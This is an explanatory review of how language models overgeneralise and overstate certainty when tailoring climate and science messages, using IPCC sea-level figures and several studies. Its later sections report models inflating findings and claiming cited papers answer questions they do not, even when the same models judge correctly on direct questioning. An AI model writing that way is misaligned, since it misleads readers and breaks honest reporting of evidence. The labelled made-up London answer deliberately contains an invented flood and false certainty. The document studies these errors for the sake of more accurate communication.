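# Factual accuracy and oversimplification when language models tailor scientific and climate messages to a reader

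## How a tailored climate answer is made, and what it means for it to be accurate

A large language model, or model for short, is a computer system that has been trained on a very large body of text and writes by predicting one word-piece after another. ChatGPT is the best-known service that uses one. People ask such services about climate change, medicine and other science. Tailoring, or personalisation, means changing an answer to suit one reader's knowledge, beliefs, circumstances or location. For example, the answer might be plainer for a child, more technical for an engineer, or set in Leeds for somebody who lives there. An answer's source is the paper, report or dataset it ought to convey.

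Tailoring changes a message's wording and sometimes its scientific content. A rewritten finding can be broader than the original, lose its uncertainty, or include a detail that no source contains or a figure from a different place. Researchers have measured these faults more in health and general science than in climate science, so conclusions about climate answers often rely on results from those fields.

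Communicators have understandable reasons to want tailoring. *CLAImate* (Rashik, Fekete and Mahyar, 2025), which describes a prototype climate chatbot for the British public, notes that official climate reports are too technical or abstract for most lay readers, and that many people see climate change as something that will happen to other countries or later generations. Local facts and familiar language might help with both problems. Good advice also varies from person to person. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electric car, which is not a high-impact purchase for someone who already lives without a car. Writing a separate version for every reader used to be far too expensive, but a model can write one in seconds. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Improving sustainability science communication*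 lists the ability to rephrase a text for a particular user among the observed benefits of these systems. The same chapter warns of false facts, subtle inaccuracies and oversimplified responses.

### How a model writes

The input to a model is a stretch of text, the prompt. It contains the user's question, usually some instructions from the company that runs the service, and whatever else the service adds. Software cuts this text into word-pieces, and from them the model computes a probability for every word-piece in its vocabulary: how likely each one is to come next. The software picks one, generally from among the more probable, and attaches it to the end of the text. Then the whole computation runs again on the slightly longer text. After "sea level will", the piece "rise" has a high probability; after "rise by", some number does. A few hundred rounds of this make an answer. In symbols,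 with w₁, w₂ and so on for the successive word-pieces:

P(answer | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model to predict the next word-piece across an enormous collection of documents, then train it further on human feedback. In their research review *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress that the output comes from statistical patterns rather than understanding. It can therefore look convincingly factual and be wrong, and catching the error often takes expertise that lay readers lack. Whether or not models understand what they write, nothing in the basic procedure checks a finished sentence against the report it describes.

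Developers can add such a step, or give the model better material at the start. Many services search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the prompt (retrieval), and many models now write out some reasoning before the answer. Both give the model more text to work from, but the model still generates the answer one probable word-piece at a time.

### How the reader gets into the prompt

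A user profile is the set of facts about a reader that a service passes to a model. In most systems, the profile is just more text in the prompt.

A questionnaire is the most explicit way to collect information about the reader. Remshard and colleagues recruited 1,201 Americans who were already alarmed about climate change and asked all of them for their age, gender, education, politics and type of community, whether they rented or owned their home, and whether they had a car. To learn what people believed, they also asked which single action cuts emissions most, what share of plastic gets recycled, and whether aerosol cans are a major cause of climate change. For one group, the researchers gave these answers to the model (GPT-4.1, from April 2025), along with a list of climate actions and their impacts, and instructed it to favour actions that were both effective and feasible. For example,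 they told it to avoid promoting heat pumps to people who did not own their home. CLAImate's questionnaire is much shorter and covers education, climate knowledge and city.

People also describe themselves without being asked. In the study by Remshard and colleagues, a second group talked to the same model with no profile and no special instructions, and it still adjusted its recommendations to whatever they mentioned. So a model can tailor its answers without anyone designing it to, and a supposedly untailored answer from the middle of a long conversation may be tailored to what the person has already said.

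Some chat services keep notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts, so a remark in March about a daughter's asthma can shape an answer about heatwaves in July. A service may get the reader's location from a form, the device or the internet address, though the internet address can easily point to the wrong town.

A profile can also be a summary of other data. *Aplaud* (2026) turns demographic records and survey responses into a short written description of a person's background, money worries and attitudes to government, and gives that to a model as input. It does this to predict how individuals will answer surveys, which is quite different from explaining science to them, but the technique would carry over. The project also uses a small set of parameters for each user, so part of what such a system stores about a person is in numbers that nobody can read as they could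 a paragraph.

In the formula above, the probability of every word-piece depends on the entire prompt, including the reader's profile. "Lives in London" makes a mention of the Thames more probable, and "little science background" makes short sentences more probable, which may leave out ranges and conditions. The model has no separate channels for style and content, so the profile can affect the accuracy of the answer as well as its style. Experiments are needed to measure how much this harms accuracy in practice.

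### One paragraph from the IPCC

A concrete source helps define "accurate". In 2021 the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, published the physical science part of its Sixth Assessment. One paragraph of that part's *Summary for Policymakers* covers sea level in this century. It calls continued rise of the global mean "virtually certain" and gives a range for 2100 under each of four emissions scenarios, measured against the 1995–2014 average.

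| Emissions scenario | Likely rise in global mean sea level by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Very low (SSP1-1.9) | 0.28–0.55 m |
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 0.32–0.62 m |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 0.44–0.76 m |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 0.63–1.01 m |

"Likely" is a technical term here, meaning a probability of at least 66% that the range covers the outcome, as the Hong Kong Observatory explains in presenting these figures. The IPCC has medium confidence in the ranges. It adds, with low confidence, that it cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 under very high emissions, because scientists don't know well enough how the ice sheets will behave.

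### Faithfulness, coverage, factuality, calibration

*Faithfulness* is the share of an answer's claims that the given source supports. To measure it, a checker splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry a single fact, and looks for each one in the source:

faithfulness = claims the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

An answer with ten claims, eight of them in the source, has a faithfulness of 0.8. The measure weights all claims equally, so a wrong number that somebody will act on lowers the score as much as a wrong date in an aside.

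*Coverage* runs in the other direction, from the source to the answer:

coverage = source points the answer keeps ÷ source points that matter

Which claims "matter" is a judgement, and readers would differ on it. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know about the 2 m tail, but a pupil writing half a page may not. The two measures can also conflict. The answer "Sea level will go on rising this century" makes one fully supported claim, so it scores a perfect 1 for faithfulness even though it leaves out nearly everything in the paragraph. A system tuned only for faithfulness could therefore learn to write very little.

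*Factuality* is whether a claim is true according to the best evidence, whether or not the given source contains it. This is closer to what most people mean by "accurate", but it is harder to check because someone has to establish what the best evidence is.

*Calibration* means that an answer sounds as certain as the evidence warrants. A forecaster with a long record can be tested exactly, for example by checking whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened. A single answer about the year 2100 can't be tested this way, but we can compare the strength of its wording with the strength of the evidence. "The sea will rise by 0.63 to 1.01 m" is too certain, while "the sea may rise" is too tentative for something the IPCC regards as virtually certain.

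An answer can copy a source's numbers correctly and still overstate their certainty. The Met Office's *UKCP18 Factsheet* (2023) gives local sea-level ranges from the UK's national climate projections. These ranges cover the middle 90% of the model results, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The IPCC judged in its Fifth Assessment that such a range has only about a two-thirds chance of containing the real outcome, and the Met Office relies on that judgement. An answer that gave the correct range but described it as "90% sure" would therefore be overconfident.

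### Where the measures come apart

Most bad answers fail on several of these measures together, which makes them easy to confuse. A few cases separate them.

Suppose an answer based on the IPCC paragraph adds that land movement since the last ice age speeds up sea-level rise in southern England and slows it in parts of Scotland. This is true, and it can be found in MCCIP (2021), from a British partnership that reports on marine climate impacts. But the IPCC paragraph does not contain it, so the addition makes the answer less faithful to its source, though no less factual. For a reader on the Thames, it may be the most useful sentence in the answer. A strict checker would still penalise it, with some justification, because a reader who follows the citation will not find the claim there.

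A summary can be faithful to its source and still be wrong if the source is out of date. In August 2022 the Met Office discovered that the code behind its 2018 sea-level projections had left a small adjustment between two baseline periods out of the figures for individual places. The Met Office's *Time-mean Sea-level Projections Update* (2023) corrected them, moving London's range for 2100 under high emissions from 0.53–1.15 m to 0.54–1.16 m. A model answering from training alone might well produce the old numbers. The Met Office considers the change of about a centimetre unlikely to affect decisions, and Slangen (2022), comparing the IPCC's sea-level projections of 2013, 2019 and 2021, found good agreement in the median values, with some differences. Other fields revise their numbers by much more, and a faithfulness score would not show that a summary relied on outdated ones.

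A newer source is not necessarily a better one to follow, either. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects a sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 m around British coasts by 2100. Human journalists, like models, can leave out the conditions behind a projection. This story gives no baseline year for the range, and readers have to guess the emissions path from an earlier remark about current pledges. A model summarising the story could not restore those conditions.

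An answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. A summary of Marine Industry News' *Thames Estuary flood defence work pulled forward because of climate change*, written for someone thinking of buying a flat by the river, might say that work on the estuary's flood defences has moved forward because of climate change, that the Environment Agency will choose an end-of-century option by 2040, and that flooding devastates communities. The article supports all three statements, but it also reports that the Thames Barrier is working reliably and that the agency expects it to keep protecting London until 2070, which is surely what the buyer most needs to know. The summary is perfectly faithful to the article and has no factuality problem. Only a check of coverage would reveal the omission, and only if whoever listed the points that matter included the barrier. In the rest of this discussion,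 *oversimplification* means leaving out a condition, limit or uncertainty whose absence changes what the reader would conclude, as distinct from simplification, which leaves out only what the reader can do without.

Finally, a statement that is true globally can be false for the reader's town. The IPCC expects sea level rise to be within 20% of the global mean along only about two-thirds of the world's coastline. In Edinburgh, for example, the Met Office projects a rise of 0.09–0.50 m by 2100 under low emissions, compared with 0.30–0.71 m in London. *Exploratory sea level projections for the UK to 2300*, a British government summary, attributes the difference to rising land in the north. The IPCC's global range for its low scenario is 0.32–0.62 m. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures use different baselines and families of scenarios, but the baselines make little difference.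 The IPCC adds 3 cm to convert its figures to a 1986–2005 baseline, and moving to the Met Office's 1981–2000 baseline adds about 1 cm more. An Edinburgh reader who took the global range as local would still expect too large a rise.

### A made-up answer for a reader in London

In the next example, the source is the IPCC paragraph and the reader is a Londoner with little background in science. The answer below is made up, not written by a model, and contains four deliberate faults.

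> *Made-up example:* By 2100, the sea in London will be a metre higher than it was around 2000. Scientists have no doubt about that figure. The rise comes from melting ice on land and from seawater expanding as it warms. Londoners have already felt the effects. In March 2019 the Thames came over the wall at Greenwich and flooded 340 homes.

It reads well, and a reader with little background would have no particular reason to distrust any of it.

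| Wording | What the IPCC paragraph supports | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "a metre higher" | 0.63–1.01 m under very high emissions, less under the other scenarios | Scenario and range dropped |
| "no doubt about that figure" | Likely ranges, with medium confidence | Certainty raised |
| "in March 2019 the Thames came over the wall" | Nothing | Event invented |
| "in London" | A global mean | Global figure given as the local one |

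The answer's score depends heavily on the checker. One reasonable split gives eight claims: the sea will be higher by 2100; the rise will be a metre; that figure is for London; scientists have no doubt about it; melting land ice contributes; warming water expands; the Thames overtopped at Greenwich in March 2019; it flooded 340 homes. The paragraph supports only the first, so faithfulness is 1/8. The two claims about causes are also true but come from outside the paragraph, so three of the eight claims are true. A stricter checker would keep "in London" attached to the first claim, find no support for it in a paragraph about the global mean, and score faithfulness at zero.

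For coverage, a fair list of the important points might be these five: the rise is virtually certain to continue, its size depends on emissions, the ranges carry medium confidence, a much larger rise remains possible, and the figures are global. The answer includes one of them. Counting the baseline years as well, which the answer more or less preserves, would make the score two out of six.

The local fault does less harm in London than it would elsewhere. The made-up answer's figure of one metre is within the Met Office's high-emissions range for London, 0.54–1.16 m, so the value is possible even though the reasoning behind it is faulty. The same figure would be above the range for Edinburgh, 0.30–0.91 m.

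Plain language does not force any of these faults on a writer. Here is another made-up version for the same reader, not much longer:

> *Made-up example:* The sea will almost certainly keep rising this century. How far it rises depends on how much greenhouse gas the world puts out. In London, the Met Office projects that by 2100 the sea will be about 0.3 to 0.7 metres higher than in the 1980s and 1990s if emissions are low, and about 0.5 to 1.2 metres higher if they are high. The real figure could fall outside those ranges, and scientists cannot rule out a much bigger rise.

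The IPCC paragraph alone doesn't contain enough information to write that. A checker given only this paragraph would mark the London figures as unsupported, and would also need the Met Office's table to pass them.

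## Findings stated more broadly than the source states them

Overgeneralisation means stating a finding more broadly than the source does. It is a form of oversimplification that omits the words limiting the finding to particular people, places or times. An overgeneralised answer is always less faithful to its source, though it may still be true.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, counted overgeneralizations by looking for three changes of wording between a scientific text and a model's summary of it. A result about a stated number or share of cases can become a generic, a present-tense sentence about a whole category with no "many" or "58%" in front of it. The past tense can become the present, and a description can become advice. The climate sentences below are made up.

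| Shift | Source | Broader version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified result to generic | "58% of the households surveyed used less energy after fitting a heat pump." | "Households use less energy after fitting a heat pump." |
| Past to present | "The restored mangroves reduced wave height in the bay." | "The restored mangroves reduce wave height in the bay." |
| Description to advice | "Streets with mature trees were cooler on hot afternoons." | "Cities should plant trees to keep streets cool." |

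The first rewrite leaves out the other 42% of households. The second implies that what happened during the study still happens. The third adds a judgement about cost, water and upkeep, which thermometers don't measure. The first two shifts overlap because a generic statement is in the present tense by definition.

In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, the original abstract reported that exposure to disinformation had harmed "participants' climate change beliefs", and gave the measured sizes of that effect and three others. ChatGPT-4 wrote that such exposure "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change". It extended the finding from the participants to people in general, changed the past tense to the present, and left out the effect sizes.

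### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts and 100 full-length medical articles. Half the abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from four multidisciplinary journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Four of the models were from the start of the project in January 2024, and six were current in March 2025.

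Two coders marked each text as "generalised" if it contained at least one of the three kinds of broad conclusion, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, also coded 100 of them and mostly agreed.

Of the three prompts, the simple one asked for a summary, the "systematic" one told the model to take a deep breath and go step by step, and the "accuracy" one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table gives the results for the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the original abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion.

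| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |

Subtracting the original 20 gives the rate of overgeneralisation that Peters and Chin-Yee report. It runs from 26 to 73% for the three worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3) and from −1 to 20% for the Claude models. The rate can be negative because it is a net figure and models sometimes narrow a claim, though they usually don't. Under the accuracy prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 61 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed one.

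The good result for Claude is not clear-cut. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries and did not differ significantly from the originals, while ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 and did. The claim that newer models did worse also has exceptions, such as ChatGPT-4.5, which did better than ChatGPT-4o.

A summary can lose a lot of detail when it broadens a finding. One medical abstract concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called it an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease.

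### Odds, and the comparison with human experts

The study's main comparisons are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

Of the medical abstracts, 20 in 100 were generalised, so the odds were 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. For ChatGPT-4o with the simple prompt, the odds were 65 ÷ 35, or about 1.86. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or about 7.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

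For the 100 full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with short digests of the same articles, written by medical experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The digests were not significantly more general than the articles, but the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. Compared with the digests, these models' summaries had an odds ratio of 4.85 for containing broad conclusions (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which could be misread as a ratio of probabilities. If 25% of the expert digests contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 62%, which is two and a half times as many and still a large difference. But the digest writers are specialists writing for clinicians, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a university press office might well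 have done worse.

### Asking for accuracy, and turning the temperature down

Summaries written under the accuracy prompt had about twice the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to people's difficulty in not thinking about a pink elephant once someone has mentioned it. Another possible explanation is that the instruction mentioned inaccuracies but not scope, and "mangroves reduce wave height" does not look like an inaccuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, broadening fewer abstracts under this prompt than under the other two. The study tested only one wording of the request, so the safe conclusion is that a general request for accuracy can't be relied on to keep a finding within its limits.

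Temperature had a bigger effect. It is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word-piece. If P(w) is the probability the model computes for a word-piece w, then at temperature T the software draws from adjusted probabilities:

P_T(w) = P(w)^(1/T) ÷ (sum of P(v)^(1/T) over all word-pieces v)

If a model gives "reduced" a probability of 0.6 and "reduces" 0.4, it writes "reduces" 40% of the time at temperature 1 and about 36% of the time at 0.7. At temperature 0 it always writes "reduced", the more probable word. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If half the summaries were generalised at 0.7, about 19% would be generalised at 0.

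Setting the temperature to 0 does not always prevent overstatement. If the model had instead given "reduces" the 0.6 probability, temperature 0 would have produced the broad version every time. Most people also cannot change the temperature, because ordinary chat services do not offer the setting. OpenAI has not disclosed what temperature ChatGPT uses, though many assume it is about 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may broaden claims because of the human feedback used in training. People who rate answers may prefer a confident, widely usable sentence to a precise but awkward one, and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Scientists' own habit of generalising, which is common in the training text, could also contribute. Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment did not test either explanation.

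### When is the broader claim a fault?

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far summaries departed from their source texts. They did not check whether the broader claims were warranted, and they acknowledge that a generic statement can be good communication. Grawitch criticizes their work on this point in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, arguing that the study measures fidelity to a text, that the journal abstracts and clinician digests used for comparison are unusually restrained kinds of writing, and that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation.

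A broad sentence is often correct in a tailored climate answer, because these answers usually explain topics on which there are many studies. "Burning coal adds carbon dioxide to the air", for example, can be stated without a sample size. Broad statements are harder to justify in a summary of one paper, because the person who asked for it will credit that paper with whatever the summary claims. They are harder still to justify when the findings come from a single survey, city or stretch of coast. Peters wrote in an email quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that a generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until one notices that it has changed the meaning of the research.

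The medical slant of the sample matters more for climate. Subtracting the medical rows from Peters and Chin-Yee's totals for all 200 abstracts shows that 88 of the 100 general-science abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion. With the simple prompt, the number of summaries of those 100 that did so was 88 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91 for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for LLaMA 2 and 86 for Claude 2. The older models therefore produced almost no net broadening on the half of the sample nearer to climate science, and the six newer models summarised only the medical half. The coding surely explains part of the small net change, because any text with at least one generic counts as generalised, even if a summary generalises further than its abstract.

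The coding would also miss a typical climate error. The made-up London answer said that the sea "will be a metre higher", omitting the emissions scenario and the range. The coding would not catch this because the answer contains no generic, no change from past to present tense and no advice. The emissions scenario limits what a climate projection applies to, as the patient group does for a medical trial, so a test built for climate would have to count answers that omit it.

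### How people and models read a generic

Whether a generic claim misleads depends on how broadly readers interpret it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, gave 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each of the 18 conclusions had a generic version, a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each one applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

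On a five-point scale, psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. Both models rated them broader than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53. DeepSeek's ratings were therefore about one point broader than those of biomedical researchers. ChatGPT-5 also rated the generics about a point more credible than laypeople did.

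The caution seems specific to the field rather than a result of education in general, since the few experts from other disciplines read the sentences much as laypeople did. If the same holds for climate, a glaciologist who writes "glaciers in this region respond quickly to warming" may mean something narrower than readers will assume, and a model may treat the sentence as broader still. This is an extrapolation, since Peters and colleagues tested no climate claims and a scale that ends in "all people" does not fit an ice sheet. A model's rating of a sentence also doesn't measure how it writes summaries.

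The results also cast some doubt on one of the three shifts, the change from past to present tense. Across all groups, people read past-tense sentences as narrower than generics. But laypeople saw much less difference than the field experts did, and still read past-tense findings as applying widely. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research (2025)* reports no difference between generic and past-tense headlines, while "some" made headlines seem slightly less general. So a change from "reduced" to "reduces" counts fully in Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, but a lay reader may hardly notice it. Their proposal that developers make models write summaries in the past tense would probably help less than stating the limit with phrases such as "in the two bays studied" or "among homeowners in Ohio".

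Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a solid finding of medium size. Of the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests that" and 6% preferred the bare generic. DeepSeek mostly agreed with them. ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic 26 times out of 50, often on the grounds that it is easiest for non-experts to use. This is also the usual argument for tailoring an answer to a beginner.

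### Abstracts that already claim too much

A model often works from the abstract alone because the full article is behind a paywall. The abstract may state the findings more strongly than the article does, so a message that matches the abstract can still overstate them.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used the model GPT-OSS 120B to assess about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The model scored, from 1 to 10, how strongly each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion stated the main result. In six of the journals, the discussion was the most cautious. Two of those six, *Sustainability* and *Agronomy*, publish on subjects close to climate. The humanities and social science journals showed no clear difference.

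Grawitch argues nearly the reverse, that discussion sections routinely generalise well beyond anything in an abstract. Both can be true, because authors use a discussion to speculate about mechanisms and wider meaning, and also to admit what might be wrong with the main result. Grawitch is writing particularly about the social sciences, where Thelwall found little difference between sections. Thelwall's evidence is limited, since all the journals come from one publisher and a single model did all the scoring with no human check. Thelwall omitted the human check on purpose, reasoning that how a model reads the claims is what matters here.

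A summary can repeat an overstatement from the abstract it is based on. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, had five models write very short summaries of about 35,000 biomedical abstracts and compared them with summaries by researchers. Between 33 and 40% of the words in the models' summaries were absent from the abstract, compared with 46% in the researchers' summaries. A model that stays close to an overstated abstract would score well on faithfulness to the abstract and still misstate the paper's findings.

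Language models may also be changing the abstracts themselves. *SciZoom (2026)* reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after researchers began to use language models, while assertive words held steady. This is consistent with models removing caution as they edit, but it doesn't prove that they do, and it covers only one field. The next section discusses summaries that drop the IPCC's own confidence terms.

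### Newer models

Every model Peters and Chin-Yee tested has since been superseded. Their title nevertheless refers to "large language model summarization" in general, the kind of generic claim their study counts, although their abstract has the narrower "many widely used LLMs". Many other papers generalize in the same way. *Frontier Lag (2026)*, an audit of 18,565 abstracts of papers that evaluate AI, reports that the odds of a claim about language models as a class rose by 23% with each year of publication.

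No one seems to have repeated the 2025 experiment on the models of late 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on two models that were newer at the time, using Peters and Chin-Yee's article as the text. The models did not reliably produce the same generalisations, though Grawitch calls this result anecdotal.

In the closest recent test, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied systems that search the literature and write long reports with citations. They measured "smoothing", their word for a conclusion more decisive than the cited documents support. Their software extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one model searches the cited documents for support and another searches them for limits and counter-evidence. A third model compares the conclusion with everything found and scores it from 1 (no smoothing)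 to 5.

Singha Roy and colleagues ran seven systems on four sets of questions. In every combination, at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or more, which they regard as materially misleading. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, the figure was 85 to 93%. These percentages are uncertain because a human annotator who scored a sample of 73 conclusions gave at least a 3 to 62% of those that the scoring model had put at 3 or more. The direction agrees with the 2025 results, but the ranking of companies does not. Two Claude models smoothed more than OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summaries. The tasks differ, so neither result refutes the other, but advice to use a particular brand will probably become outdated.

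Instructions also worked better this time. Singha Roy and colleagues gave two of the systems the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| What the system had | Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
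| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

In the original runs, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 2%, so both wrote largely from search snippets. A system can't restore a condition it never read, which may be why the instructions had a much larger effect when the documents were supplied with them. But Peters and Chin-Yee's models also had the text, and asking them for accuracy still backfired. The results may differ because the newer instructions were more specific or because the models were newer, and the two experiments can't separate these explanations.

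### Right when asked, too broad when writing

A model may write an overstatement that it would reject if asked about it directly. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, measured this in a task where models told a researcher whether anyone had already studied a given question. This task is not public messaging, and the experiment bears on climate answers only because the models made a related error, describing papers as covering more than they did.

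Zyskind took 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a 2026 conference on language modelling. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and the search tool excluded them, so the right answer each time was that the question was still open. Six systems, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, responded to every question in two separate sessions. In one they wrote an ordinary answer. In the other they had to say YES (studied) or NO (not studied), using the same retrieved papers. The reporting gap is the difference, in percentage points:

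reporting gap = share of NO judgments − share of ordinary answers that plainly call the question open

GPT-6-Astra answered NO for 98% of the questions but plainly called them open in 8% of its ordinary answers, a gap of 90 points. The other five systems had gaps of 30 to 62 points. The ordinary answers seldom claimed outright that somebody had done the work. They typically called the question open and then described related papers as having done most of that work.

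GPT-6-Sol was asked whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. It answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper on simulating privacy decisions, but that paper had tested other settings and used far more of each user's history. When asked separately, with the same evidence, Sol answered "NO."

To count such cases, Zyskind had GPT-6-Astra grade how much of each question a cited paper covered, without seeing the answer that cited it. The systems had said 43 times that a paper nearly or fully answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind asked the same systems to check the papers separately, mostly with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34. In a larger set of questions, made by altering ones that published papers had answered, three of the systems rejected 120 of their 138 wrong claims and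 kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

The reporting gap was larger in more capable models. Across 22 models that read identical papers, it had a correlation of +0.81 with a public capability score. Part of this correlation arises because weak models sometimes said YES to open questions, and a model that misjudges a question has no correct judgment to obscure. But the share of plain answers on the conference questions also fell as capability rose (a correlation of −0.75), which those errors don't explain. Very similar earlier work seems to trigger the problem. When Zyskind replaced the most similar paper in the list with one that shared only the topic, the share of blurred answers fell from 61% to 33%.

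Zyskind tried a remedy called a *rebuilt answer*. The system gives its YES or NO judgment and checks each cited paper separately. A fixed template, rather than the model, then produces the final text, which starts with the judgment, states what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and lists the rest as related work. Astra's share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95%. When all six systems worked from the same lists of papers, the average rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the models to open with their judgment raised the average only to 63%, because they still described the earlier papers in the same inflated way.

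A climate service could similarly ask the model, as a separate question, whether a finding holds beyond the region or group studied, then build the sentence from its reply. This would check each claim before the writing instead of after. Nobody has tested this on messages for the public, and the template would repeat any wrong judgment the model made. About one in five of Claude Opus 5.5's judgments on the conference questions were wrong. Plainer wording also may not change what readers do. Zyskind had other models play the researcher and choose between pursuing the project as new and first explaining how it differed from earlier work. After the rebuild, the share that chose to explain first fell from 70% to 39% with one pair of simulated readers, but only from 52% to 49% with the other.

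## Uncertainty lost when science is simplified

A summary can report the scope of a finding correctly and still overstate how certain the scientists were. Climate science has an unusually clear standard for judging this, because the IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, often called calibrated language. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the approach, which the IPCC still followed in its Sixth Assessment.

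### Likelihood and confidence

The likelihood scale turns a probability into a word.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The categories overlap, so anything very likely is also likely. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a fact without a qualifier.

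The confidence scale rates how well founded a finding is, as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Authors judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. More of either tends to raise confidence, but no formula combines them. The result is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance.

A finding can have both a probability term and a confidence level. The IPCC's sea-level ranges, for example, are "likely", with medium confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors omit the confidence level beside a probability when it is high or very high, so a stated "medium" indicates lower confidence than an omitted level would.

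### What the sea-level range loses

The sentence "The sea will rise by 0.63 to 1.01 m", when written about very high emissions, omits a chance of up to one in three that the rise falls outside that range. The word "will" is too strong there, but it is harmless in "The sea will go on rising" because the IPCC calls continued rise virtually certain.

A writer who keeps only the upper end of the range, "a metre", presents a rise of that size as settled. If the remaining third of the probability splits evenly above and below the range, which the IPCC paragraph doesn't say, the sea has about a one-in-six chance of rising more than 1.01 m. A planner who prepared for exactly the midpoint, 0.82 m, could face nearly even odds of a larger rise, even though that figure looks more neutral. Both figures also leave out the low-confidence possibility of a rise approaching 2 m. Mastrandrea and colleagues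 encourage authors to report such extremes because risk depends on the size of the consequences as well as their probability.

### How often models change the certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers or rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version of each finding sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical person's were. But people agreed only weakly with one another, so the percentages are uncertain.

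The models changed the certainty of findings in 37.5 to 64% of their paraphrases and 44 to 75% of their newspaper versions. Human journalists changed it in 24% of their versions of the same findings, although they had not worked under the same conditions. Three of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two did each about equally often. When the models worked on whole abstracts, all five raised certainty at least three times as often as they lowered it, but Belem and colleagues have not fully checked that measurement against human judgment.

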